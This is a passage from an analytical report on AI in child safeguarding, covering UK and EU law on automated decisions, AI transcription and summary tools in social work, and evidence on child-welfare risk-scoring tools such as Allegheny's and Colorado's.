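In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed the information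 was a trade secret, the company would have to give it to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

For a family, such an explanation might be that the score would have been medium instead of high if nobody had made a second referral that year. The mother could then reply that the second referral was about a different child, whereas she would struggle to challenge a list of 300 weighted variables.

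Neither judgment binds British courts, because both came after the UK had left the EU's legal system, but judges may take them into account. The new British test is also slightly different, because Article 22A concerns whether a person was meaningfully involved, while SCHUFA concerned how heavily someone relied on a score. If a conscientious official reads every file but gives the score great weight, the decision might pass the British test and still be open to dispute under the EU one.

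### The AI Act and its gaps

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when checking it would have revealed an error. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which arguably includes enough time to review a long file properly.

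Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of a listed system. It covers decisions that people make with the system's help, so it applies more widely than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The list includes several uses connected with safeguarding. Among them are systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, such as home care for a disabled adult. The list also covers police tools that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, systems that prioritise emergency calls, and software that helps judges research facts and apply the law, which could be used in care proceedings. Recruitment software is also listed, so a tool that screens applicants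 for jobs in a children's home would count.

Child protection investigations have no entry of their own. A risk score used to decide whether to investigate a family does not obviously concern eligibility for a service, since most families do not request an investigation. A lawyer could argue that protection is itself an essential service for the child, but the wording is ambiguous. If the narrower reading is right, software that decides whether the state investigates a family is not high-risk, even though software that decides whether the family receives a grant is.

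The education entries in the Act's high-risk list cover admissions, assessment and cheating in tests. They do not cover software that scans pupils' searches for signs of self-harm, and transcription tools are generally not on the list either. A tool used for a listed purpose may still fall outside the high-risk category if it only does preparatory work and does not profile people. Separately, the Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

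The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Act generally does not apply to English councils, but they may still benefit if a supplier that also sells to agencies in Ireland or Germany builds the same controls into every version of its product.

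### Three ways to handle one referral

Suppose a council's model scores each referral from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of serious harm and recommends closing any that score below 20. A referral about a boy's bruised arm scores 14.

**The software closes it unread.** This is almost certainly a solely automated decision, and probably a significant one. The council would need a ground for using health data and would have to provide all four safeguards. It could not answer a complaint by blaming the software. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO stated that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an AI agent do the work. The same data protection principles apply to councils. An equivalent agency in the EU would need a law that authorised the decision and contained suitable safeguards.

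**A worker approves fifty recommendations an hour.** In the 72 seconds she has for each, she might spot a duplicate, but she can't read the boy's history and consider whether the two explanations of his bruise make sense. The council may have given her full authority to disagree, but in *Meaningful human involvement* the ICO asks whether she can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect. She doesn't have time to, so these closures are probably solely automated too. A council that assumed otherwise would probably not have offered anyone the safeguards, and would be breaking the law with each significant decision.

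A reviewer could test this from the council's records. In a seven-hour day the worker approves 350 recommendations. If a careful reader would disagree with 4% of them, she should reject about 14. A month without a rejection would strongly suggest that she was not really reviewing them. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence, because the model might usually be right. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered similar human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found it little more than symbolic. Under SCHUFA, an EU court could also treat the score itself as the decision.

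Suppose a worker reads each file and departs from the model's recommendation when the facts warrant it. In one case, she notices that the school reported a similar bruise in the spring, rings the teaching assistant and sends the case to a strategy discussion. In the next, she agrees with the model and closes the referral. If she understands what the score can and cannot show, she was meaningfully involved in both decisions, so Articles 22B and 22C of the UK GDPR apply to neither. Article 22 of the EU GDPR probably does not apply either, because her own reading of the file determines the result. Article 86 of the EU AI Act might one day give an EU family in this position a right to an explanation, but only if the model falls within the Act's high-risk list.

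### Lawful but indefensible

Even the careful worker could make an indefensible decision. Suppose she relies on an AI-generated summary that omits a burn the boy suffered last year, and closes the case without opening the original notes. She has considered the information in front of her and used her own judgement, so her involvement may well be meaningful under Article 22A. But she could have found out about the burn, so she could not defend closing the case. The data protection test is mainly about whether a person had real influence over the decision, and much less about whether they knew enough to make it.

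The council that closes referrals automatically could also, in principle, comply with every article. It might find a lawful ground, explain each closure clearly and have a trained reviewer reconsider any case within a month of a request. But if nobody requested a review, no one at the council would have read about the boy, and he would still be at home with the man who gripped his arm.

Most AI assistance in safeguarding falls outside these rules, because a person makes the final decision or because the software only drafts and summarises. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, notes that wider data protection law and other public sector rules will often require human review and transparency even when Article 22 does not. A council must process personal data fairly, and it must assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to put people at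 high risk. But these general duties do not specify how long a supervisor should spend on a referral.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused". It recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and objected that large technology companies could pass liability to the organisations using their systems. For now, a mother whose case the careful worker closed or escalated has no right under Article 22C to be told that a score played any part. She can ask the council for the personal data it holds about her, which may include the score, but she would first have to suspect that a score existed.

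## AI-written notes and case summaries

These legal safeguards mostly do not cover AI-written notes and summaries, yet the people who decide what happens to a child may know little about him beyond what is in those documents.

### From speech to the official record

A social worker visits the boy with the bruised arm and starts an AI transcription tool on her phone. The tool records only sound, so if the boy looks at his mother before he answers, or there is no food in the kitchen, the note will leave that out unless the social worker says it aloud or adds it later. If she wrote the note from memory, she would probably begin with whatever had struck her most, but when she starts from a finished draft, she has to notice that something is missing before she can add it.

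Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript by finding the words that best fit both the sound and the words around them. Where the sound is poor, it relies more on what people usually say, so its mistakes tend to read like ordinary sentences. "He wasn't here on Sunday" can become "He was here on Sunday". The software also has to identify who is speaking. If a grandmother accuses the mother of something and the software attributes her words to the mother, the transcript can read as though the mother admitted it.

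Engineers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number people spoke. An hour's conversation might contain 9,000 words, so a rate of 5% would mean 450 errors. Most would be harmless, but the formula gives a lost "um" the same weight as a lost "not". A supplier's accuracy figure therefore does not show how often the meaning changed. An average also hides differences between speakers. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the tools can perform worse for people with some accents, those with speech impediments and those whose first language is not English.

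Some systems have also invented speech. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper software in 2023 and reported in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that it added phrases or sentences nobody had said when transcribing about 1% of audio segments. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence. Recordings with longer silences produced more of them, which is worrying for anyone recording a child who is struggling to describe abuse. Speech recognition has improved since then, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to the tools now on sale.

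A language model next turns the transcript into a case note or a completed form, following a template and instructions from the supplier or the council. It has to leave out most of the conversation, sort the rest under headings and reword it. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, about similar tools in healthcare, describes medical humanities scholars' argument that such software works more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because it selects and rewords what it records.

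Finally, the social worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system, where it becomes the official record. She can check it against her memory of the visit, but a colleague who opens the file a year later cannot, and may repeat a false sentence in an assessment or a statement to the court.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and prejudice?*, its study of these tools in social work, in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and also spoke to managers who bought or evaluated them and to technical experts. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on care law, notes that the work covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. The study had five main findings, which Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription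 in social work records* (2026) lists in full:

- Shortages of money and staff are leading councils to try out and adopt the tools. In 2025, 85 councils were using one particular product, according to Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, in an article with the same title as the study.
- Councils' evaluations concentrate on efficiency and pay less attention to the effect on people who receive care.
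- Almost all the social workers reported real benefits, but not equal ones. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.
- Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but they disagree about how reliable the output is and how much checking it needs.
- There is no consensus on when to use the tools. Some councils have banned them from statutory work, and some police forces have banned them from meetings with social workers and children.

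The most serious error interviewees described was a draft that mentioned suicidal thoughts nobody had discussed. The charity CARE writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records. In the case Bruff described in the webinar, however, the social worker noticed the passage and removed it before it reached the council's system.

Drafts also contained less dramatic errors, such as wrong names, or descriptions of the weather and the family's pets when the social worker needed a record of how the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

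None of the interviewees said that such errors had stayed in their own notes, but some believed they had seen them in colleagues' notes. Interviewees may not have noticed their own errors, and reports of employers disciplining staff over unchecked notes give them little reason to admit any they did notice. Some social workers checked each draft line by line, which took so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the file.

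The study is based on 39 interviews, and the researchers did not compare drafts with recordings, so it cannot show how often errors reach the record or whether AI-drafted notes are worse than the ones they replace. It is stronger evidence that councils have not answered these questions themselves. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may do as well as an overstretched social worker writing her own notes, or better.

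The interviews also raised concerns that better software would not remove. Some children disliked having a recording device in the room because it reminded them of police interviews, and some social workers would not use one with an adult who had paranoia or schizophrenia. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers has pointed out that writing gives a social worker time to think, though James Arrowsmith, a partner at Browne Jacobson, replies that someone exhausted and typing up notes in the evening is unlikely to reflect much. Arrowsmith was more concerned by the institute's finding that some staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans, because the software may then shape the decision as well as record the evidence for it.

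### Counting the hours saved

At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, explained why his council adopted Magic Notes. The council's children's social workers were working nine hours a week beyond their paid hours and spending about a third of their time on administration. The council first tried the tool in its adult protection team, which had many vacancies. Morgan said that staff there saved "up to nine hours a week on average", which could mean that nine hours was either the typical saving or the largest. The council has since trained 1,100 staff, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly.

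Swindon Borough Council, which piloted Magic Notes in 2024, reported that the tool cut the time staff spent on case notes and assessments by around 60%. Neither council's figure shows how many errors stayed in the records, whether the notes left out anything important, or how the time saved affected families. To answer the first two questions, someone would have to compare a sample of finished notes with the recordings. Ideally, they would do the same for notes social workers wrote unaided, since those contain mistakes too.

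Morgan reported that records were more detailed and accurate, and quicker to produce. He requires staff to edit every note, and first-line managers to check that notes are personal to the family. He also planned to repeat, after a full year, the council's original study of how staff spend their time, which would be better evidence than early impressions. He called the tool a Dictaphone with a typist built in, and said the council does not use it to analyse anything. His own example of a supervision meeting fits that description less well, because the tool turns an hour's conversation into a list of agreed actions, which involves judging which remarks were commitments.

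### The same needs in different words

A note can mislead through its tone even when every statement in it is true. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether language models describe men's and women's care needs differently. As Lepone (2025) reports in *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*, he used the adult social care records of 617 people to create pairs of notes that differed only in the person's gender. He then had models including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 summarise both versions, which gave him nearly 30,000 pairs of summaries to compare.

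Gemma's summaries tended to describe men's health problems more directly and to play down women's. In one pair of summaries, the first described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. With the gender changed, the second described an 84-year-old woman who, despite her limitations, was independent and could manage her personal care. Llama 3's summaries showed no comparable difference.

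A manager deciding how much home care each of them needs could easily give the man more. A reviewer would have no reason to object to the woman's summary, since each phrase has some basis in her notes and the reviewer never sees the man's version. Parker similarly points out that a social worker may find low-level gender bias harder to spot than a false statement.

Rickman's results show that two models can treat the same notes differently, so a council cannot assume its tool is fair because another one passed. They do not show that current tools are biased, because both models are now old. His method costs little enough for a supplier to repeat it whenever it changes the underlying model.

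### A court report in Victoria

In 2023 a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT while drafting a report for a court that was deciding how to protect a child. The report mentioned a doll that was part of the concerns about the child because someone had used it for sexual purposes. ChatGPT described the doll as an "age-appropriate toy" (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025, *AI is being used in social services*).

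Unlike the invented suicidal thoughts, the doll was real, but ChatGPT described a sign of danger as something harmless. An age-appropriate toy would normally count in a parent's favour, so a judge who relied on that sentence might have underestimated the risk to the child.

OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, examined the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). It found signs of ChatGPT throughout the report, including language that did not match staff training or child protection guidelines. The worker had also entered personal information about the case into ChatGPT, which OVIC treated as disclosing it to OpenAI, an overseas company, and releasing it from the department's control. OVIC concluded that the department had broken two privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from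 unauthorised disclosure.

The department's own review suggested that the problem might be wider. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the review covered a year of cases handled by the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Opening the website does not show that someone used it for casework, and unusual wording is uncertain evidence of AI. But staff had received no specific training or guidance on these tools, so the department had done little to prevent their use in casework.

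In September 2024 the regulator issued a compliance notice with six required actions. The department had to block ChatGPT and similar tools, including Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot, for two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*. The department accepted the findings. Kirwan reports in *Ban imposed on generative AI by Australian child protection services* that the worker no longer works at the department and that, in the regulator's view, the errors did not change the agency's or the court's decisions.

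A two-year block that began in late 2024 would have ended in late 2026, and neither the regulator nor the department appears to have said publicly what replaced it. Approving a tool with a proper contract would deal with much of the confidentiality problem, but it would not stop a model from misreading the significance of a doll. Later models also write well enough that odd phrasing might no longer reveal their use.

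### When the public thinks it fair

Most of the carers in an English survey experiment were willing to accept AI note-taking under certain conditions. Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?*, gave each carer one of three versions of a story about someone called Alex having a care needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool recorded and summarised the meeting, and the social worker checked the summary. The third described the same tool but did not mention a check. The carers rated the process on measures such as transparency, impartiality and whether it treated Alex as a person.

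When the story mentioned no check, ratings fell sharply on almost every measure. With a check, the AI version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether Alex could give enough information for a fair decision. It did worse on privacy and on treating Alex as a person rather than a case. Meers, who presented the results at the CELCIS webinar, said the effect extended to people's view of the whole process, not only the tool.

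The carers who commented fell into four groups: enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists who saw the tools as a necessary evil, and opponents of any AI in social care. The cautious adopters were the largest group and wanted a human check, clear information and a chance to consent.

The experiment measured opinions about an imagined assessment, so it cannot show whether a check makes the record accurate. It also does not show what the carers thought a check involved. They might not approve of the two-minute skim that some social workers described to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a council that tells families "a social worker checks every note" would be relying on the ambiguity of "checks".

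### From case file to summary

Summarising a long file involves an extra step, because the software may first have to find the passages worth summarising. DBT's *Redbox*, the Department for Business and Trade's description of an assistant for civil servants, sets out the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into short passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. It converts a question into a vector in the same way. Systems of this kind often compare the two by calculating

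similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the passage is about the same thing as the question. The software passes the most similar passages to a language model, and the model drafts its answer from those.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) now uses a tool to summarise referrals about people who may be unsafe to work with children or vulnerable adults. It published an official transparency record for the tool in October 2026, and Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The tool processes the evidence in each referral submitted through the online portal and produces a PDF of the key information, with a citation to the source document for each point. The summary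 appears when a caseworker first opens the case.

The system uses three models, all on Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the text, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B captions images, and Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles search. GPT OSS 120B is an open-weight model that Amazon hosts, so referrals do not go to OpenAI, and the DBS states that the data is not used to train the models.

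About 16 caseworkers use the tool at triage, the first look at a case. They receive about 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) states that they still review the evidence and make every decision. According to the *DBS referrals guide*, they can close a case at triage or send it further into the process, which typically has five stages for cases without automatic barring.

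The DBS tested the tool first on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even a perfect result on the 140 real cases would leave considerable doubt. If the tool seriously misrepresented 2% of referrals, there would still be about a 6% chance that 140 randomly chosen cases contained no failures. At 1,200 referrals a month, that failure rate would affect 24 cases a month. A tester would also have to read each whole file to find what its summary had left out.

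One of the five risks the record lists is that caseworkers may rely too heavily on the summaries. The DBS plans to address this through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these measures mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. His objection slightly undervalues quality assurance, which could catch some mistakes if the checker reads the original file. But the timing of the summary makes his worry more serious, because a caseworker who sees it before the evidence forms a first impression from it, and confirmatory bias can then affect how she reads the rest of the file.

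### How a faithful summary can miss the decisive page

The DBS also lists inaccuracies, omissions and unsupported conclusions among the risks. It uses citations, human checks and two automated controls. A reasoning check tests whether each statement follows from the available evidence, and a grounding check tests whether the answer stays within the passages that the search retrieved. Both can catch invented statements, but Illingworth points out that neither tests whether the search retrieved the right passages.

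A hypothetical 180-page referral concerns a teaching assistant accused of shouting at pupils. The software divides it into 400 passages and retrieves the 20 closest in meaning to a question about harm to children. The minutes of a disciplinary meeting match the question well. A cleaner's statement on page 143 says she found the storeroom locked from the inside one evening, and that a pupil came out a few minutes after the assistant did. She does not mention harm, abuse or touching, so her statement ranks 31st and the language model never receives it.

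The summary then describes the shouting accurately and cites the minutes, and when the caseworker clicks on the citation, it opens the right page. The summary might even state that the evidence contains no other allegations, which would be true only of the 20 passages, not of the whole file. This is an omission, an error in which an AI output leaves out a fact that mattered, so nothing on the page looks wrong.

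A summary's precision is the share of its statements that the evidence supports, and its recall is the share of the important facts in the file that it includes. If the file contains five facts that could change the decision, and the summary includes four of them and makes no unsupported statements, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. Grounding checks test precision, so a blank summary would pass them because it contains no unsupported statements.

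Retrieval is not the only cause of omissions. The software might fail to recognise handwriting, or a caption might mention a child's arm but not the marks on it, so a search for injuries would miss the photograph. Giving the language model the whole file would remove the search step, but the model would still have to leave most of the file out of its summary. The passages invented by a transcription tool instead add false information. If a social worker's note already contains a false sentence about suicidal thoughts, a summary that repeats it will be grounded in the file and will cite the note.

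In *How to make a good quality barring referral*, the Disclosure and Barring Service asks employers for first-hand witness statements and specifies that it does not want summaries. The cleaner's exact words matter because she did not know what they might mean, and someone summarising them could leave out the lock because they did not know either.

A tired caseworker might miss page 143 too, and a good summary might draw attention to something she would have skimmed past. A useful test would therefore compare caseworkers with and without the tool on the same files. The DBS could also measure recall directly by putting a decisive fact on a random page of each fabricated referral and counting how often the summary includes it.

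The existing statistics of the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) are unlikely to reveal the problem. In its annual report, the DBS (2026) gives a barring quality rate of 99.94% for 2025–26, based on closed cases that it later judged to have had the wrong outcome. It can count only the mistakes that come to light. People who were wrongly barred have a strong reason to challenge the decision, and 268 barred people appealed that year. If the DBS closes the case of a dangerous teaching assistant at triage, he will not appeal, and the pupil from the storeroom may never know that anyone referred him.

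## Risk scores and automated alerts

A caseworker can check a summary against the file, but she cannot check a risk score that way, because the score is a numerical prediction of what will happen to the child next, which no file contains.

### From past records to a number

To build a risk score, developers need past records, an outcome to predict, a model and usually a cut-off. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool that a large county in Colorado tested on reports of child abuse and neglect. Its developers used about 500,000 records of children reported to agencies in the state between 2010 and 2014. They chose to predict whether an agency would remove the child from home and place them in foster care within two years.

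Fitting a model means finding how much weight to give each recorded fact so that the results best match what happened to those children. The Colorado developers used a form of logistic regression, which calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of removal, each x is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each b after b₀ is the weight for the corresponding fact. In this example the weights are invented: b₀ is −4, each earlier referral adds 0.5, and the earlier removal of a brother or sister adds 1.2. A boy with two earlier referrals has a z of −3 and a probability of removal of about 5%. If the agency once removed his sister, z rises to −1.8 and the probability to about 14%. The real model could use several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

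The tool then sorted children into 20 bands and showed staff the band number as a score. A score of 1 meant a less than 0.5% chance of going into foster care within two years, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen also displayed the percentage, but staff seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings. Anyone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily take it for a 75% risk, when the actual figure was 14%.

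A cut-off turns the score into an instruction, such as "investigate at 18 or above". A lower cut-off misses fewer children at risk but leads to more needless investigations, so managers have to choose where to set it.

### Why removal is not the same as harm

Grimon and Mills explain that the developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data. But removal is an agency's decision, so a child whose injuries nobody noticed is recorded as unharmed, and a child removed mainly because the family was poor is recorded as having been in danger. If social workers used to remove children more readily from one group of families, a model that predicts removals accurately will give that group higher scores.

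The prediction can also affect the outcome. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. If the investigation instead leads to help and the child stays at home, the high score looks like a mistake.

The inputs may also lack some of the most important facts. The Colorado model did not use the current allegation, because the text of new referrals never reached the state's servers. If the family of the boy with the bruised arm had no history with the agency, he would probably get a low score, however bad the bruise was.

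Organisations do not always distinguish predictions of removal from predictions of harm. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) describes the Pennsylvania county's tool as predicting a later foster care placement. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Staff who read only the web page could mistake a prediction about what the county will do for one about what the parents will do.

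Removal is still a useful stand-in for harm. Grimon and Mills compared the Colorado scores with hospital records that the developers had never seen, and found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. This is good evidence that the scores are informative about groups of children. It does not justify a supervisor putting a score into the rule p > W/(M + W), because the rule requires the probability of serious harm to this child, not the probability that an agency will remove him.

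### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its screening tool in August 2016 and describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. The tool covers reports of possible neglect, such as poor hygiene or inadequate housing. Pennsylvania investigates physical and sexual abuse separately, without the tool, according to NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle*.

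The first version used demographic details and records of child welfare, crime, public mental health and addiction services, and welfare benefits. It combined two models, one estimating the chance that someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate, and the other the chance that the child would be removed from home if it did. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped the benefits records and added birth records.

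Before running the tool, a call screener gathers information about the report and recommends whether to investigate. This order is better than the one at the Disclosure and Barring Service, where the AI summary comes first. The screener then sees a single number, the highest score for any child in the report on a scale of 1 to 20, and passes everything to a supervisor, who makes the decision. In the years that researchers have studied most closely, a removal score of 18 or above produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, but staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved. Families cannot learn their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

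In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use. That spring, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit from a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. Their lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," according to NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals. The Justice Department was looking into the tool under the Biden administration, but it is unclear whether that inquiry continues.

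### The dispute over the tool

The county's director of human services, Erin Dalton, argues that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Screeners could already look up most of the records, but no one can read and weigh hundreds of facts about a family during a phone call. An ethical review that the county commissioned found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The county also points out that the usual alternative is a manual assessment or checklist rather than unaided judgement. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), about two thirds of US states use a version of one risk assessment that staff fill in by hand, and most of the others have their own checklists.

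Critics reply that a family's past contact with public services is a poor reason to suspect it now. HRDAG (2023), a group of statisticians who work on human rights, examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union and worried that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, who cannot erase the records behind their scores. A mother who sought treatment for depression years ago might then face more suspicion than one who went untreated or paid for private treatment, which leaves no public record.

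Much of this disagreement arises because Dalton compares the tool with a tired screener who has ten minutes, while the critics compare it with an agency that judges parents on what they are doing now. Several studies are relevant to the first comparison because they show what staff do once they have the score.

### When the score was wrong

Soon after the launch, a fault in the Allegheny system caused some database searches to return zeros instead of the real figures, so it showed the wrong score for some referrals. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both sets of scores with what staff did. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate.

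Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals before and after it was introduced, but they chose differently. Among referrals that a correct calculation would label mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also used their own judgment. Staff investigated 66% of referrals when the label appeared on the screen, but 57% when it appeared because of the fault. Some displayed scores were too low. Among referrals that displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so staff were apparently noticing real need.

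This is encouraging, but staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those families may have warranted investigation for other reasons, since the study could show only that a score was wrong, not that the decision was. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. These screeners could also open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed, advantages that others might lack. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had previously made decisions without the scores. The protection that De-Arteaga and colleagues observed could therefore weaken as the older staff retire.

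### Racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened if Allegheny had investigated every family with a high score. They used data from August 2016 to May 2018 and also observed and interviewed screeners. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions with the tool, the gap was 9 points. Staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole referral and allowed for the tool's limitations.

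The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The main finding survived:

| Share of children investigated (corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
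| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool hardly changed the existing gap, because staff offset most of what it would have added. The figures are a strong argument against basing decisions on the score alone, although the researchers acknowledge that a gap does not prove unfairness, since need may differ between groups.

The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was right more often than staff using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected data the staff were right more often (50.4% to 48.4%). This comparison is weak evidence for either, especially because "right" meant agreeing with the outcome the tool was built to predict, while the staff were trying to decide whether a child needed help now.

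Other places have had different results. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After agencies adopted risk-scoring tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among children from poorer families.

### A trial that followed children to hospital

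The best evidence that a score can protect children comes from the Colorado trial. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams deciding whether to investigate could see the score for only one group. Each team had about five members, who listened to the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. Teams did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

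Researchers tracked the trial's 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions for injuries. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Yet the teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among all the referrals. Based on the meeting notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared staff from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to discuss recent changes.

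The p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual limit of 0.05, and although the researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance, they had not committed to combining them in this way. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so the trial is weak evidence about race. It is also part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who developed tools of this kind. The result may still be right, but another county should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the 21% figure.

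Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of team discussions about 207 referrals in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Some of the referrals came with a score. Staff took notice of very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and often explained away a score they disagreed with by saying it relied too much on the past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. If that is typical, scores either help mostly by changing what teams discuss, or help less than the trial suggests.

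Grimon and Mills tested the score as one item in a discussion among five people, so their trial does not support an automatic cut-off. They could not test a cut-off directly, for legal and practical reasons, but their simulations suggest that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

### The English models

England's main test came earlier and went badly. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, published the results of models it had built with four councils to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a case would lead to a child protection plan within a year of a contact. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 24 models reached the average precision of 0.65 that the researchers had set in advance as their standard. Average precision summarises how many of a model's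 flags are correct as the cut-off for flagging a case changes.

On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Seven of the eight outcomes happened to 2–7% of children. If 50 of 1,000 children were going to experience one of these outcomes, a model with those averages would flag 25 children, ten of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50 at risk. Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably help. A social worker who trusted the lack of a flag could have dismissed a justified concern.

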